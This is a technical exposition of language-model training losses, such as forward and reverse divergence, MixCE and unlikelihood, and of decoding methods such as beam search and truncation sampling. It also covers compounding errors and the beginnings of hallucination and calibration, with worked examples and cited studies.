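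If a model puts a share ε of its output outside the support of the data (a leak of ε), its forward divergence is at least −ln(1 − ε). A divergence of d nats therefore means the leak is at most 1 − e^(−d). This bound is useful for a single token, where a divergence of 0.01 nats means a leak of at most 1 percent. But over 500 tokens, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats, and up to 99.3 percent of the model's texts could then lie outside the support.

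The likelihood loss depends on how much probability the model gives to text outside the training data, but not on which text receives it. The loss is the same whether that probability goes to harmless gibberish or to working instructions for a nerve agent, provided that the data contain neither. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about models that generate images. Some probability has to go outside the training data, because every new sentence is outside it. According to the paper, the model's architecture controls where this probability goes, and regularization (techniques that limit overfitting) controls how much there is. For example, the design of the restricted cats-and-dogs model sent some of it to "the dog sat".

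Testing on fresh text from the source gives some information about where the model puts probability outside the corpus. The loss on fresh text falls if that probability goes to sentences the source produces, and stays high if it goes to garbled ones. But among texts the source never produces, the test doesn't distinguish dangerous ones from harmless ones.

The softmax also gives wrong text some probability, because it never outputs exactly zero. If all logits lie between −10 and 10 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least e^(−20)/50,000, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is negligible for one token, but small probabilities can add up over many tokens and many steps. If 49,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of 10⁻⁷, their total probability is about 0.5 percent at each step, and the chance of drawing at least one of them in a text of 200 tokens is about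 63 percent. Training can make each of these probabilities smaller, but to exclude a token altogether, a program has to override the softmax, for instance by setting the token's logit to minus infinity.

### When the direction stops mattering

Lucas and colleagues also give the main reply to this criticism of likelihood. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a separate check on output quality would be redundant, because any probability on spurious text takes probability away from real text, which lowers the likelihood. In the two-model example, the data distribution itself would beat both models under either divergence. The divergences rank the models differently only because the developer had to choose between two poor fits.

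The direction of the divergence therefore determines which errors an imperfect model makes, and it matters less as the fit improves. But a model that matched its source perfectly would still write the bad text once in a thousand times, because the source does. The reverse divergence has the same optimum. It penalizes text that is rare in the data, so it does not protect against a falsehood that many people repeat.

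We can check which way a real model errs, without knowing P, by comparing the average negative log-probability it gives to human text with the average it gives to text drawn from the model itself. If Q equals P, the two averages are equal. Model 1 averages 1.05 nats on human text and 1.10 on its own output, so it gives its own output less probability, on average, than human text. Model 2 averages 2.32 nats on human text and 0.11 on its own output.

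In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2. They took 5,000 passages from each of three collections of English text and let the model continue the first 50 tokens of each. On average, the model gave the human passages a higher probability than its own sampled ones, which is the pattern of model 1. Today's base models fit text much better than GPT-2, so their excess may be smaller.

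### A claim that likelihood training narrows the output

Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stability as a Liability* that stable likelihood training instead concentrates a model's probability on a few patterns and makes its text repetitive. They define *mode collapse* as nearly all of a model's probability falling on a set of texts much smaller than the set of all possible sequences. Under their theorem, if the model can reproduce the corpus exactly and training is stable, nearly all the probability ends up on the training texts.

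This conclusion describes memorization, not repetitive writing. By the same definition, the counted distribution for the cats-and-dogs corpus has collapsed, even though it gives every sentence its observed frequency. A model that reproduced a million different books in the right proportions would also count as collapsed.

Meng and colleagues also state that a model can concentrate on only some of the training texts without additional penalty. This contradicts the formula for the forward divergence, which becomes infinite if the model gives any training text zero probability. Their proof wrongly treats the divergence as a convex function of the network's weights. It also uses the squared gradient as an upper bound on the distance from the minimum, but for a smooth convex function the quantity they use is a lower bound.

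In their experiments, Meng and colleagues added a feedback mechanism to the training of small language models and varied its strength. They measured what proportion of the output consisted of high-frequency words:

| Feedback strength | High-frequency words in the output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22–28% |
| 0.05 | 56–68% |
| 0.2 | 100% |

The models collapsed only when the researchers switched on the feedback mechanism. With ordinary likelihood training, about a quarter of the output was high-frequency words, which is not a sign of collapse because common words make up much of human writing too. Meng and colleagues also report that perplexity rose as output became more repetitive, which means the models were moving away from the minimum of the forward divergence. The experiments show that the feedback mechanism damages language models, but they are not evidence that maximizing likelihood does.

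Ordinary models sometimes get stuck in repetitive loops. Zhang and colleagues associate this with programs that search for the most probable continuation, whereas plain random sampling from the same models tends to produce incoherent text.

### Penalizing chosen tokens and dropping surprising examples

If likelihood training leaves too much probability on bad text, one remedy is to name the bad text in the loss. Welleck and colleagues did this in 2020 with *unlikelihood training*, which adds a second term at each position:

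loss = − log Q(x_t | context) − a Σ_c log(1 − Q(c | context))

The sum runs over a list of unwanted tokens c, and a sets the weight of the penalty. To discourage repetition, for example, the list can contain the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. When a is 1, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 nats to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01.

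The gradient of the new term on the unwanted token's logit is a × Q(c | context). Ordinary likelihood training already applies a gradient of Q(c | context) to the logit of every token that did not occur at that position, so unlikelihood training multiplies the unwanted token's existing gradient by 1 + a. Like the original gradient, the larger one never brings the token's probability to zero.

The advantage over the likelihood loss is that developers can specify what they do not want. But they have to list it in advance, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and they can list only tokens. A program can easily find repeated words, but it can't list the tokens that would make a sentence false, because the same token can be right in one sentence and wrong in another.

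Kang and Hashimoto proposed *loss truncation* in the same year. It averages the ordinary loss over only the training examples whose loss is below a threshold, so it drops the examples to which the model gives the lowest probability. They reasoned that a corpus contains errors and that a mass-covering loss makes the model spread its probability to cover them. Once a model has learned texts A and B, dropping the thousandth of the corpus with the highest loss would remove the bad text.

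Loss truncation would also remove a true and useful text that occurred once in a thousand times. LeBrun and colleagues found that likelihood training already gives rare, well-formed sentences too little probability, and loss truncation can only make this worse. A common error has a low loss, so it stays in the corpus.

### Mixing the forward and reverse losses

Zhang and colleagues wanted a loss that penalizes both kinds of error, so they combined two cross-entropies into one objective, which they call MixCE:

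loss = − η E_P[log Q(x)] − (1 − η) E_Q[log P(x)]

E_P averages over text from the data, and E_Q over text from the model. The first term is the ordinary likelihood loss. Zhang and colleagues compare the second term to human evaluation, in which people judge the quality of a model's output. The mixing weight η is between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, model 1 has the lower loss when η is above about 0.59, and model 2 does when η is below that.

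The second term cannot be used alone because it has the wrong optimum. For the source with two good texts, it is lower for a model that always writes A (0.694 nats) than for a model that matches the data exactly (0.700 nats). The reverse KL divergence avoids this because it also contains the model's negative entropy, which penalizes narrow distributions. Zhang and colleagues left out the entropy term, reasoning that the forward term already keeps the distribution broad.

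They first tested their objective on artificial languages in which they knew P. Each token's probability depended only on the previous token, and some pairs of tokens never occurred. They trained small networks on 50,000 sequences and compared the learned probabilities with the true ones. The table gives the results for a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, with pair frequencies taken from web text. The first column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and is zero for a perfect fit.

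| Loss | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Average probability of an impossible pair |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (likelihood) | 0.081 | 0.000150 |
| Reverse KL | 0.330 | 0.000006 |
| MixCE, using the true P | 0.074 | 0.000114 |
| MixCE, approximated | 0.079 | 0.000142 |

Reverse KL cut the probability of impossible pairs by a factor of 24, but its overall fit was four times worse. Mixing the two cross-entropies improved slightly on likelihood by both measures. The approximated version, the only one that works without knowing P, kept about a quarter of the improvement in fit.

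The approximation works as follows. Zhang and colleagues replace log P(x) in the second term with P(x). The gradient of the average of P(x) over text from the model is then equal to an average over text from the data:

E_P[Q(x) × gradient of log Q(x)]

The corpus supplies samples from P, so nobody needs to know P(x) itself. But Q(x) is a product of many token probabilities, and for a long text it is too small for a computer to represent. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight each token by its own probability instead. If q is the model's probability for the observed token, the final method amounts to maximizing

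η log q + (1 − η) q

This blends the log score with the plain probability score, which rewards overconfidence. If "sat" follows "the cat" two times in three, a model gets the best average score by giving "sat" a probability of 0.73 at η = 0.5 and 0.91 at η = 0.1. The method sharpens the distribution, which removes probability from unlikely text of every kind. It trains only on text from the corpus, so it gives the model no more information than the likelihood loss does about which unseen texts are bad.

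Zhang and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on 50,000 texts from each of three sources, using either the likelihood loss or MixCE. In the table, Mauve is an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human texts, with 1 as the best score. Diversity is the proportion of short word sequences within a text that are not repeats. Except where noted in the table, they sampled from the unmodified model distribution.

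| GPT-2 large, likelihood → MixCE | WikiText | WebText | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 18.2 → 23.4 | 14.1 → 14.7 | 22.0 → 21.0 |
| Diversity (human text) | 0.90 → 0.88 (0.89) | 0.87 → 0.82 (0.84) | 0.87 → 0.86 (0.85) |
| Mauve | 0.75 → 0.95 | 0.81 → 0.94 | 0.87 → 0.94 |
| Mauve, with tuned removal of unlikely tokens | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.89 → 0.94 |
| Readers' votes for each (no preference) | 85 → 135 (95) | 79 → 139 (97) | 119 → 111 (85) |

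The large gains in Mauve are weaker evidence than the readers' votes, because the measure is fragile. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a line break to the end of every text in a set brings its score against the original set below 0.01. When they compared 100-token fragments instead of whole texts, both WikiText models scored 0.93, so much of the apparent gain must have come from the texts' lengths or endings. Readers clearly favored MixCE on two of the three sources and had no clear preference on the third.

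Removing unlikely tokens at sampling time gave the likelihood-trained models much of the same benefit. For the small and medium versions of GPT-2, models trained with the two losses then had nearly equal Mauve scores. For the large version, MixCE kept an advantage on WebText and WritingPrompts.

The loss of variety is easy to miss in these figures because the diversity measure counts repetition only within a single text, so it would not detect that a model had stopped writing text B. Perplexity on real text would detect this, and on WikiText it rose from 18.2 to 23.4. The MixCE model therefore gives each real token about 0.25 nats less log-probability on average. Over 100 tokens the difference is 25 nats, which makes a typical human passage of that length many billions of times less probable. When η was set to zero, leaving only the approximated reverse term, the output degenerated.

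One version of Pang and He's GOLD algorithm (2021) has the same gradient as the approximated reverse term alone. They applied GOLD to tasks such as translation and summarization, where one good output is enough and variety matters less. Ji and colleagues' TaiLr loss (2023) approximates the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(x) and Q(x). This distance is symmetric, so it counts excess and missing probability equally. It is 0.30 for model 1 and 0.49 for model 2, so choosing the model with the smaller distance would still select model 1, which writes the bad text 30 percent of the time.

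### Sharper and flatter pre-training

MixCE was a method for training GPT-2 further. Wu and colleagues changed the loss from the beginning of training, in models with between 1 and 20 billion weights. They started from the view of the likelihood loss as a reward of 1/q for the observed token, and generalized it to

reward = (1/q)^((1 − q)^β)

With β = 0 this is the ordinary loss. Negative values of β raise the reward and make the trained distribution sharper, and positive values make it flatter. The change is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary gradient by q^(1 − (1 − q)^β), which for the two values they tested gives the following factors:

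| Probability of the observed token | β = −0.25 (sharper) | β = 0.5 (flatter) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.93 |

These changes are mild, and the models reached similar perplexities with all three settings. In separate runs, Wu and colleagues gave a reward of −0.1 to every wrong token outside the 100 most probable. This strengthens the downward push on those tokens by about 10 percent, so it works like weak unlikelihood training on the whole tail of the distribution.

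Wu and colleagues conclude that a model with a sharper distribution is a better starting point for later training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program samples answers from the model and rewards the correct ones. This contradicts a common view that a flatter distribution helps because the model tries more things.

Results from their largest model partly support them. After 600 billion tokens of training and before any reinforcement learning, its average benchmark score was 60.4 with the sharper loss, 59.5 with ordinary likelihood and 59.4 with the flatter loss. The researchers also calculated the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers to a mathematics problem is correct, which averaged 66.8 percent with the sharper loss, 63.1 percent with likelihood and 64.8 percent with the flatter loss. In this case, sharpening did not remove the variety the model needed to find correct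 answers.

The evidence from reinforcement learning itself is weaker. For the model with 4 billion weights, the results on mathematics problems after 1,000 steps were:

| | Sharper | Likelihood | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 21.3 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| At least one of 64 answers correct (%) | 50.4 | 51.0 | 50.1 |

The sharper model was a point ahead of the flatter one in accuracy at step 700, but this lead was gone by the end. Ordinary likelihood had the lowest accuracy but the highest chance of at least one correct answer. All these differences are under one point, too small to show which loss is better.

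### Why likelihood is still the standard

The reverse divergence is hard to use mainly because it requires the true probability P(x) of text the model has just written. The forward divergence requires only samples from P, which the corpus supplies. To use the reverse divergence on natural text, researchers have to replace P(x) with something they can compute. One option is the probability from another model trained with likelihood, but that model has the same errors on unlikely text that the new loss is meant to correct.

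Another option is an *adversarial* loss, which uses a second network, the discriminator, to tell real examples from generated ones. An ideal discriminator outputs P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)), which determines the ratio of P to Q. This worked well for images, although Lucas and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to miss parts of the training data. Text is harder because tokens are discrete, so the chosen token does not change smoothly with the weights. Zhang and colleagues cite Caccia and colleagues (2020), who showed that adversarially trained language models often produced higher-quality but less varied text.

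Likelihood also takes less compute than a loss that needs samples from the model, because a transformer scores every position of a real text in one pass but produces a sample one token at a time. The approximated form of MixCE avoids sampling, but its best mixing weight varied from one data set to another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the right weight would take too much compute in pre-training.

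Broad coverage also helps later reinforcement learning, which can raise the probability of an answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Wu and colleagues drew 16 answers per problem when they trained this way. If text B were the correct answer, model 1 would have a 99.9 percent chance of producing it at least once in 16 attempts, and model 2 a 15 percent chance. Model 1 would also produce its bad text in nearly every batch, where a reward could lower that text's probability. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues' results on coverage favor a base model that misses few good answers.

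The success of Wu and colleagues' sharper loss is consistent with this. Their loss changes the gradient by at most 14 percent and left perplexity about the same, so their models lost nothing comparable to text B. Reward-based training often includes a reverse divergence at this later stage, but that divergence measures the distance from an earlier version of the model, whose probabilities a program can compute exactly.

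## Drawing text from the learned distribution

A trained model supplies only next-token probabilities, so a developer must choose a *decoding method*, a procedure that turns these probabilities into text. Different methods can produce very different text from the same model, and the decoding method causes some faults that seem to come from likelihood training.

### Sampling, greedy choice, beam search and temperature

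The simplest method is to *sample*, which means drawing each token at random with the probability the model gives it and stopping at the end-of-text token. By the chain rule, each text then appears with exactly its probability under Q. Every other method changes these probabilities.

*Greedy* decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It can miss the most probable text, because the probability of a token may be split among many continuations. Suppose a text begins with "A" with probability 0.6 and with "B" with probability 0.4. Ten equally probable texts begin with "A", so each has probability 0.06, while one of the texts that begin with "B" has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses "A" and produces a text one sixth as probable as the most probable one.

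*Beam search* keeps several partial texts at once. At each step, the program extends every partial text on its list with every token in the vocabulary, then keeps the n most probable results, where n is the *beam width*. The search stops when the most probable text on the list is complete. In the example, a width of 2 keeps both "A" and "B" after the first step and finds the most probable text at the second. Wider beams miss fewer probable texts, but finding the most probable text is hard in general, and no practical width guarantees it.

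*Temperature* is a sampling setting, a number T by which the program divides every logit before it applies the softmax. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which in theory always gives the same text for the same prompt, although in real systems the text sometimes varies.

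A temperature below 1 sharpens each choice of token separately, which is different from favoring the more probable whole texts. In the example with "A" and "B", a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of starting with "A" from 0.6 to 0.69. If the program could instead square the probability of every whole text and rescale, that chance would fall to 0.22, because the probability of "A" is split among ten texts.

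### The most probable text is not a typical one

If a coin lands on heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. The probability of that sequence is 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so it almost never occurs. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8 percent. About 97 percent of the time, the number of heads is between 50 and 70.

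The coin has an entropy of 0.97 bits per toss, and nearly all sequences of 100 tosses have a negative log-probability within a few bits of 97. Information theorists call such sequences *typical*. The sequence of 100 heads has a negative log-probability of only 74 bits, so it is not typical.

Greedy decoding and beam search look for the equivalent of 100 heads. Sampling produces typical texts, each of which is individually very improbable.

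### Empty translations and repeated phrases

The clearest evidence of this problem came from machine translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a transformer model. Adding a token can only lower the probability of a text, so once their program had one complete translation, it could drop every partial translation that was already less probable. The table compares this exact search with the usual methods. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

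| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty except for the end-of-text token. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the model was badly wrong and that translation systems worked only because beam search missed the most probable translation often enough.

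The empty text can be the most probable output because a translation's probability falls with each added token. If each token of a good 30-token translation has a probability of 0.5, the whole translation has a probability of about 10⁻⁹. An empty output with a probability of 10⁻⁶ is then a thousand times more probable, even though sampling would almost never produce it. At the same 0.5 per token, a good 10-token translation has a probability of about 10⁻³, well above that of the empty output. This fits the finding that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

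Wider beams therefore make translations worse once the search gets close enough to the model's most probable translation. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) reviews earlier studies of this "beam search curse". Many of them attributed it to a bias towards short sentences, and others to the network's design or training.

In open-ended writing, the usual fault is repetition. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that beam search used far fewer distinct three-word sequences than human writers, whatever the beam width. In one of their examples, only plain sampling and *nucleus sampling*, a variant that leaves out the least probable tokens, avoided repeating text in a loop.

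Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, reached the opposite conclusion to Stahlberg and Byrne. (MAP, or *maximum a posteriori*, decoding means choosing the most probable output.) They found that translation models reproduced various statistics of their training data well, but that beam search outputs deviated from them. The most probable translation was so improbable that they called it "essentially arbitrary". They recommended *minimum Bayes risk* decoding, which picks the translation with the greatest expected similarity to the model's other likely translations. An approximate version gave competitive results.

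Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that the most probable text can be bad even under a perfect model. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a share ε of the training examples contains one of 10 bad outputs instead, such as a copy of the source sentence. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a good translation remains the most probable as long as ε is below one third. But if a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, ε must be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would make a bad output the most probable one, although a perfect model would produce such an output only once in a trillion samples.

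Yoshida and colleagues then ran exact search on larger models. The most probable response was empty for 70.7 percent of 1,000 prompts to LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. It was empty for 16 percent of prompts to Alpaca and 7.7 percent to Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions. LLaMA's most probable response was nonempty mostly for factual questions with one right answer, where the probability is not divided among many good wordings. In a translation model, the probability of the empty output fell as sentences got longer, but the probability of each good translation fell faster.

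These results show that a model's most probable text being bad is not evidence, on that basis alone, that the model is bad. They do not establish whether the empty outputs come from noise in the data or from errors in the models, and Yoshida and colleagues say that current models do not fit their data perfectly.

Fixing the length of the output partly remedies the problem. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, it was nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a complete sentence. Stahlberg and Byrne had found a similar effect. On about half of their test set, exact search matched beam search's BLEU score of 37.0 when restricted to the same output lengths, and scored 37.9 when given the length of the human translation. Fixing the length alone does not prevent faults such as repeating the prompt. Yoshida's thesis,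 *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), also describes *conditional beam search*, which uses a trained classifier to look for probable texts on the condition that they are not empty, repetitive or otherwise degenerate.

### Small errors at every step

Sampling has the opposite weakness. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10 percent chance of a spelling error. The most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than misspelled. But a sampled story has 10 errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none.

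Errors of this kind come from the *tail*, the small probabilities that likelihood training leaves on unsuitable tokens. If unsuitable tokens have 1 percent of the probability at each step, the chance that a 500-token text contains none of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

One unsuitable token can also spoil the text that follows. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) shows this with a 5-gram model smoothed by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution. The model's text is locally coherent until it draws a word that never followed the previous four in the corpus. The next context is then new as well, so the model can draw only from the uniform distribution, and the rest of the text is a jumble of unrelated words.

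### Truncation

*Truncation* sets the probabilities of some tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest to add up to one. Hewitt and colleagues explain it as undoing the smoothing that training added. They treat a neural model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. An ideal truncation rule would keep exactly the tokens with nonzero probability in the true distribution.

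Developers have proposed several rules:

- *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens.
- *Top-p*, another name for nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- *Min-p* keeps every token with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.
- *Epsilon sampling* keeps tokens above a fixed probability ε.
- *Eta sampling* lowers that threshold when many tokens are plausible. It keeps tokens with a probability above the smaller of ε and √ε × e^(−h), where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution in nats.

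Hewitt and colleagues proposed the last two rules. The following example compares all five, using a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with 1 percent of the probability spread evenly over the unsuitable ones. In the peaked context, three suitable tokens have probabilities of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.01. In the flat context, 4,500 suitable tokens each have a probability of 0.00022.

| Rule | Tokens kept in the peaked context (3 suitable) | Tokens kept in the flat context (4,500 suitable) |
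|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 1 | 4,319 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 3 | 0 |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 3 | 4,500 |

Eta sampling does best here partly because the example follows its assumptions. One of these is that models smooth less in contexts where many tokens are plausible, which Hewitt and colleagues call their most tenuous assumption.

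GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 excludes every other continuation, while eta sampling allows several. But when a prompt listed countries with their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital, and eta sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues accept that top-p may be better for answering questions.

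In their experiments, whether they truncated mattered more than which rule they used. Plain sampling from GPT-2 small had a Mauve score of 0.59, compared with 0.87 for top-p and 0.88 for eta sampling. For the largest GPT-2, the scores were 0.88, 0.94 and 0.94. When people judged which of two endings more plausibly belonged to a document, they chose eta sampling over top-p 159 times to 118, with 17 ties. In a separate comparison, they preferred human endings to both.

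The methods differed more in how often they escaped repetition. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times. GPT-2 large kept repeating in 47 percent of texts with top-p sampling and 26 percent with eta sampling. When the next-token distribution is sharply peaked, top-p often allows only the token that continues the loop.

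Later rules have not clearly improved on these. In 2024 Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produced text of higher quality and more variety than other rules. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalysed their evidence and found that min-p did not improve quality, variety or the trade-off between them compared with temperature-only sampling, top-k and top-p, all of which date from 2020 or earlier.

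### What else truncation removes

Truncation gives some texts a probability of exactly zero, which likelihood training cannot do. But truncation selects tokens by probability, regardless of meaning. If a model gives each successive token of an explosives recipe a probability of 0.9, all the usual truncation rules still allow the model to generate the recipe.

Truncation also removes much legitimate text. Suppose a model matches the data distribution exactly, and truncation removes 2 percent of the probability at each step. A human passage of 500 tokens then survives with probability 0.98⁵⁰⁰, so the truncated model could produce only about 1 in 24,000 such passages. Its forward divergence from the data is infinite. Most of the excluded passages have close substitutes that contain no rare tokens, so a reader may not notice the loss.

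Some texts have no close substitute. Hewitt and colleagues warn that truncation could stop a model from discussing names and topics that are already rare. They also say they do not know which kinds of text truncation rules exclude, because the rules act on individual tokens and their effects on whole texts are very hard to work out.

### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, argued in 2023 that errors doom token-by-token generation. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

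(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 500, this is the same 0.7 percent as before. However small e is, the probability falls towards zero as answers get longer.

A version of this formula is always true. Let e_t be the chance that token t makes a correct answer impossible, given that one was still possible before. The chance of a correct answer is the product of (1 − e_t) over all tokens. The exponential decline follows only if e_t stays about the same from token to token. In many answers, only a few tokens are decisive. If an answer of 500 tokens has five decisive tokens, each with an error rate of 2 percent, and the other 495 are safe, it is correct 90 percent of the time. With an error rate of 2 percent on every token, it would be correct only 0.004 percent of the time.

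The argument also assumes that a mistake is final, which is true only for some requirements. A writer who makes a mistake in a sum can notice it two lines later and correct it, so the rate of mistakes may be much higher than e. But if a text must never contain instructions for a nerve agent, no later sentence can repair a breach, and the chance of a breach depends on how often the model reaches a context where one is likely.

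### Experiments on a model's own text

The usual explanation for compounding errors is *exposure bias*, where a model trained only on real text has to continue text it generated itself. If that text is slightly odd, the model's next prediction may be worse, which makes the text odder still.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages written by people and passages written by the model itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of human passages would be much better, and the advantage would grow with the length of the passage. They used plain sampling because truncation might have hidden the effect.

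| Length of the passage (tokens) | Readers' quality rating, human → model passage | Readers' consistency rating, human → model passage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 → 3.72 | 3.43 → 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 → 3.33 | 3.75 → 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 → 3.59 | 3.93 → 3.80 |

Ratings were on a scale from 0 to 5. Using the model's own passages lowered the quality rating by about 1 percent and the rating for consistency with the passage by about 3 percent. Neither gap grew with length, and automatic measures gave similar results.

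The researchers also shuffled the words of human passages before the model continued them. This lowered an automatic quality score by 6 to 10 percent, but the drop shrank as the model wrote more text after the shuffled passage, an effect He et al. call *self-recovery*. The smoothed 5-gram model, by contrast, could not use an unfamiliar context at all.

These experiments are good evidence that fluency doesn't steadily worsen in short texts. But the passages had at most about 100 tokens and the continuations 20, and nobody checked whether the text was true or whether a long argument held together. A single wrong step in a proof can invalidate everything after it while the prose stays fluent. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignored its context would pass their test while writing nonsense.

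### When the model family fits

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied compounding mathematically. Their subject is *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Training a language model is a special case in which each action is a token. They measure error with the squared *Hellinger distance*, D² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², summed over whole texts. If the model family contains the true distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

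D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / N

where M is the number of models in the family and N is the number of training texts. The length of the texts does not appear.

For example, with a million candidate models, 100,000 training texts and δ = 0.05, D² is at most 0.00034. Texts that the source never produces each add their full probability Q(x) to D², so their total probability is at most 0.034 percent. This bound holds whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. LeCun's e is not constant in this setting, because longer training texts give the program more tokens to learn from, which lowers its error per token.

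The bound depends on the model family containing the true distribution and on the model using the same weights at every position, as transformers do. With separate weights for each position, the number of candidate models grows with length, and so does the bound.

Foster and colleagues' experiments partly support the theory. Networks that learned to control a simulated walking figure or play an Atari game did not get worse relative to the expert as episodes grew longer. But in the task most like language, closing brackets in the right order, errors increased with length. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex network, and support this with a measure based on the size of the expert network's weights. If they are right, the theorem still holds, but its requirement of the same family at every length is hard to meet for real text.

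### When the family does not fit

Real models are probably misspecified, meaning that no model in the family matches the source exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors can then grow with the length of the text. Even if the best model in the family has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the source, maximum likelihood may choose one whose squared distance is ε² times the length, up to a constant factor and capped at the measure's maximum.

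For example, suppose model A is perfect on 999 prompts in 1,000, but on the remaining one it gives every token of the right answer half the probability it should. Model B writes unsuitable text 39 percent of the time on every prompt and is otherwise perfect.

| Length of the answer (tokens) | Model A's divergence (nats) | Model B's divergence (nats) | Maximum likelihood chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
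| 100 | 0.07 | 0.49 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.49 | B |

Model A is better for users at both lengths. But its failures on the rare prompt add 0.69 nats per token, so with long answers they total more than model B's frequent errors.

A different training method could avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator from the statistics literature keeps the error within a constant multiple of the best model's, however long the text is. The estimator compares every pair of candidate models on whole texts and limits how much any one text can count. That takes far too much computation for a large model.

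Changing the loss on each token does not solve the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that trains by adding up per-token losses, there is a case where the trained model's error is larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to text length. But in their construction the best model's error is only 2^(−n) for texts of length n, so the trained model's error is also negligible for long texts. The construction also uses separate weights for each position. They describe finding a stronger example as an open problem.

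They also studied softmax models with fixed features, in which training adjusts only the last layer. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows only as the logarithm of the length, let alone a constant one. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the linear factor by any chosen constant by using more computation. These are worst-case results for a simplified model, so they do not show how fast a real transformer's errors grow.

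## Why a model fitted to true text still states falsehoods

A language model can state falsehoods even if every text in its corpus is true and training has gone well. Suppose a prompt asks for somebody's birthday and the corpus doesn't contain it. The forecast with the best expected log loss gives each day of the year a probability of 1/365. But sampling from this forecast produces a specific date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

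Researchers call these plausible false statements *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance, and likewise for every other percentage. For a language model, we can group texts by the probability that Q gives them. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability under Q as under the data distribution P. This is a much weaker condition than Q = P. A model that gives every text the same probability is useless, but it is still calibrated because it has only one group, whose total probability is 1 under both distributions.

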